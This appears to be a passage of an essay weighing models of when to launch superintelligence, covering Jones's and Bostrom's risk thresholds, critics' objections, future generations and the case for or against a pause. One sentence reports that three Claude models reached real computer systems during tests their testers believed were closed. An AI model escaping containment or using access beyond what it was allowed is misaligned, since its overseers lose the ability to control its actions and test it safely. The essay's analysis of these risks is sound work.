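In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single event, and people choose either to adopt the AI permanently or never to adopt it. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the largest risk worth taking in each case.

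| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little in the lower rows because utility has a ceiling. If γ is 2, utility can rise only from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven. Half of that gain disappears because people would get richer without AI anyway. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility for gambles of this size.

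The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, since the hundred-and-fiftieth year can be as good as the fiftieth. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. With 1% mortality added, future well-being counts for 2% less each year, and halving mortality reduces this to 1.5%. That makes total future well-being a third larger, which by itself justifies a 25% risk. Nearly all of the jump from 5% to 29% comes from lower mortality, so the case for taking large risks depends much more on medicine than on growth.

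Jones's first model leaves out ordinary growth, and both of his models leave out the chance to make AI safer. Tom Houlden added these in a 2024 post, also called *'The AI Dilemma'*. In one of his cases, ordinary growth of 2% a year after the AI is switched off cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. He also tested a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause was worthwhile only if utility flattened slowly and people either discounted the future very little or got the larger reduction in risk. People whose utility flattens quickly are more cautious, but they gained too little from the pause, probably because they would run the AI so briefly that there was little risk left to reduce.

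### Longer lives against survival

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from medicine. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will die without some breakthrough. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

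(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life now. Bostrom treats the formula as a point about life expectancy and doesn't claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable. The formula also compares only two options, launching immediately and never launching.

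His next model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers it by two percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so 2% of people lose their chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss are about equal. In general, life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

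(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year). With these values, the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

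Slow safety progress can be a reason to launch sooner, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold for launching at once is 69%, so people facing a 50% risk should not wait. This follows from the assumptions, but it also shows how strange they are, since a team that had made almost no progress on safety could use that failure as a reason to launch.

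Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. The table gives the best delay if the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
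| Each extra year of life also adds less than the last | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes people more patient here because most of the 1,400 years are so distant that they hardly count. A better life after success makes people less patient. The last row takes into account that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them today. None of these changes is very large, and a starting risk of 5% always leads to an immediate launch.

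### Why hurry first and pause later

In the model so far, safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because they can then study that system and use it to help with their work. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that.

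Suppose such a system is five years away, and the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year until then. The risk will be about 39% when the system is ready. A pause of 1.3 years would roughly halve this, to 20%. Five more years would only reduce it to about 16%, and about 12% of people would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, it is best to launch after the 1.3-year pause. Under his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", people should also shorten the five years before the system is ready if they can, because they would reach the period of rapid learning sooner.

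The recommended launch would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, even after the pause and with everybody following the plan.

The rapid learning is also an assumption, and nobody has measured it. Researchers can study a dangerous system safely only if they can contain it. In 2026 three Claude models reached real computer systems during what their testers thought were closed exercises, so a system can do harm before its official launch. The pause also requires a developer who is able to stop, and Bostrom estimates that the leading company is a few months ahead. If competition prevented the pause in this example, people would face a 39% risk instead of 20%, and they would face it sooner because development had been rushed. Anyone who accepts his argument should therefore want reliable arrangements for the pause before speeding anything up.

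### What the critics reject

Some objections concern what the calculations omit. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why everyone would get the longer life when the rich might keep it to themselves. If only one person in a hundred lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 54, and the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 25%. Even that limit would be far too high for the other ninety-nine, who would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

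Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome. People who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after success would be good, the limit on acceptable risk would be about 49%. Jones and Bostrom both leave out such outcomes, and their likelihood is hard to estimate. But anyone who takes the danger of a small group seizing power seriously has to include them.

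Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom says could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90%, they might sensibly wait 50 years. A commenter complained that he models AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely such medical progress is. Bostrom's replies on LessWrong offer no estimate either. He notes that progress on longevity has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up to have their body frozen for later revival, even though this may already work. More limited AI systems might speed up longevity research, which he counts as another reason to put off any pause until late in AI's development. It is also a reason to build those systems before superintelligence.

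Another objection is to how the model adds people up. A 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same life expectancy as a certainty that 97% of people die while the rest live to 1,400. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, yet the first seems worse, because the human race would survive the second. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are reasons to dislike the second plan, but they don't explain why the first would be acceptable. Jones acknowledges the same problem in his own model and says that many people's instincts would lead to more cautious limits.

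The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that hardly anyone has the preferences Bostrom assumes. He argues that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, and wouldn't answer 20%, or even 1%. Jan Kulveit similarly wrote on LessWrong that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis. This is a large omission, since that wish may be the strongest preference on Kulveit's list.

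Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and suggests requiring a solid majority of the world's population instead. Defenders of an early launch can reply that a dying woman who would gladly take the risk doesn't consent to waiting either. But her illness would kill her even if nobody built anything, whereas a failed launch would kill healthy people who had refused the risk. That difference supports requiring much more than the approval of a company's board.

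Bostrom's general defence is that he was working out what one moral view implies, that he doesn't endorse that view as the whole truth, and that the paper doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a deniability clause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the paper repeatedly states conclusions without saying that they depend on that view, as when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy. They have a point about the presentation, but that doesn't show that the calculation is wrong for someone who cares only about people alive today.

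### Counting future generations

That view, called person-affecting, counts only effects on particular people, usually those now alive. If humanity died out painlessly after everyone had lived a long and happy life, nobody would be worse off, so on the strictest version nothing bad would have happened. On an impersonal view, the extinction would be a terrible loss, because all the good lives that could have followed would never exist.

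Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known arguments for the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated how many people the stars could support and concluded that every second of delay in settling them means losing an enormous number of possible lives. But he argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes only about 1% of the time available, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify it. He also noted that people who care only about those already alive have more reason to want speed, so the 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it looks.

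*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) calculates the AGI launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. Waiting is dangerous here too, because a pandemic or a nuclear war might end humanity first. People should wait as long as the relative fall in AI risk outweighs the background danger in the meantime. The formula is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. In the table, AI risk again falls by a tenth each year.

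| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when the AI risk has fallen to | Wait if it starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | 0.1% | about 1% | 29 years |
| A government that fears destruction in war | 1% | about 9% | 8 years |
| The average person alive today | 2.5% | about 19% | 8 months |
| Someone with ten years left to live | 10% | about 48% | none |

People who agree completely about AI could still prefer launch dates decades apart. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier date than the young and healthy, and adds that the best date for people alive today is even earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off. Binder warns that sharing a new safety technique could make extinction more likely. The technique might lower the risk from 15% to 8%, which would be enough to persuade a frightened government to launch but still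 far too dangerous for humanity as a whole.

When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk depends on whether AI also lowers mortality. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, since people would be staking an endless future on a limited gain. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every future generation would live longer. Part of that high figure comes from assuming a constant birth rate, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In another of his examples, with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%. Both figures also rest on the assumption that people must adopt AI now or never. If they could adopt a safer version a century later, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives, and the case for a large risk would disappear.

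The strict person-affecting view is hard to believe. Habryka asks us to imagine that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, which almost any politician would call a catastrophe. He also argues that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled away humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. That is slightly unfair to Bostrom, because his simplest formula requires at least a 3% chance of success, which no alchemist could have offered. But a gamble with a 10% chance of success would pass that test, and humanity would almost certainly not have survived two of them.

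On the impersonal view, if 10^23 people might live in the future, the interests of the eight billion alive today become negligible. One LessWrong commenter called this a ghastly moral stance. Even if a future with more happy people is better, it isn't obvious that people now must make sacrifices to bring it about. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen discusses Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's answer that people ought to choose the option that is best for the far future when the stakes there are vastly greater than those in the near term. Someone who thinks living people have special claims can reject this answer.

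Surveys don't settle whether most people think extinction would be uniquely bad, because the answers depend on what people are told. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in 2019 that most people, when asked without further explanation, didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity. Most did when told that the survivors' descendants would have a long and very good future.

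Even a fairly small concern for future people can greatly lengthen the best delay before launch. One commenter reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from nearly 19% to about 6%.

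### The value of waiting to learn

It is often worth waiting for better information before making a decision that can't be undone, and a decision that risks extinction is the extreme case. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when some of the harm it might do is irreversible.

For people alive today, testing a system before launch is valuable mainly when someone can fix the problems the tests reveal. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of killing everyone, and two years of tests would show which it is. On Bostrom's figures, launching at once gives people an average of 1,120 years of life. About 5% of people would die while waiting for the results. If a deadly system could never be repaired, waiting would give an average of about 1,075 years, slightly less than launching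 at once. If researchers could make it safe in another ten years, waiting would give about 1,275. Someone who cares about future generations would wait in either case, because the tests remove a 20% chance that those generations will never exist.

Real tests would be less informative. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In the example with five years to go and slow progress, the average pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 3.2, and the average risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In some other cases, good results allow an earlier launch. He concludes that people should choose a rule for responding to evidence instead of fixing a launch date, and that the rule is useful only if those in charge are willing to follow it.

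Waiting does irreversible harm too, since a later cure won't bring back the people who die before it arrives. It also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that a superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered diseases. In Binder's model, waiting for ever is never best as long as this background danger doesn't fade away. Even a small yearly chance of extinction eventually becomes a near certainty, so any gamble on superintelligence is better than never taking one. At 0.1% a year, however, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving the next century. The danger of never having superintelligence is therefore a good argument against a permanent ban, but a weak one against waiting a few decades.

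### The dispute over a pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The requirement for public support is close to the consent Häggström asks for. The statement doesn't give an acceptable level of risk, but scientists would hardly call a 20% chance of extinction safe, so the requirement for scientific consensus is much stricter than Bostrom's thresholds.

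Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban with no time limit, though according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced humans. Andy Burnham's appeal of November 2026 is much milder, and its four guardrails do not include a pause.

The prohibition in the *Statement* covers superintelligence and not AI in general, so researchers could keep using systems like the one that found rentosertib. This weakens the comparison with refusing surgery. People would lose whatever superintelligence could add to ordinary medicine and more limited AI, but they could still launch it later. How much they would lose depends on how far medicine could get without superintelligence, which Bostrom left open.

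Bostrom's case against pausing is mostly practical. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- A pause that came too early might achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.
- Developers might move to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes with less oversight.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress was explosive once the pause ended.
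- Enforcing the pause might require a system of surveillance that outlived its purpose.
- A temporary pause might become permanent, because each group of leaders could find a reason to wait a little longer.

One commenter replied that most of the items on Bostrom's list describe failed pauses, and that a proper pause would also cover chips and algorithms. The commenter added that governments already control nuclear material without having become totalitarian, and thought large data centres were no harder to control at present. This fairly answers the fear of surveillance, but the other items remain, because people who campaign for a good pause may get a bad one. Racing can also go wrong, and Bostrom's list covers only the failures of pausing. A fair comparison would be between a badly run pause and a badly run race, in which a company with a two-month lead skips its final safety work.

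He distinguishes pauses by who would impose them. A company with a clear lead could use it to work on safety, and the pause would end when a rival caught up. This avoids most of the dangers on his list, but a lead of a few months is shorter than the 1.3 years in his example. A government could make all the companies in its country pause for longer, but it might exempt its own military. An international agreement could stop everyone, but it would be the hardest to negotiate, verify and end.

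Häggström also worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei, who describes many ways in which AI could go terribly wrong in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) but insists on pressing ahead. Amodei would have to ignore half of Bostrom's paper to take encouragement from it, because its argument for speed assumes that developers can stop at the end.

Bostrom and the supporters of a prohibition therefore have some common ground. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems came within reach, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. A longer prohibition would need inspectors too. Governments could start training inspectors and testing their methods now, without agreeing on how long a pause should last or how much weight to give future generations.
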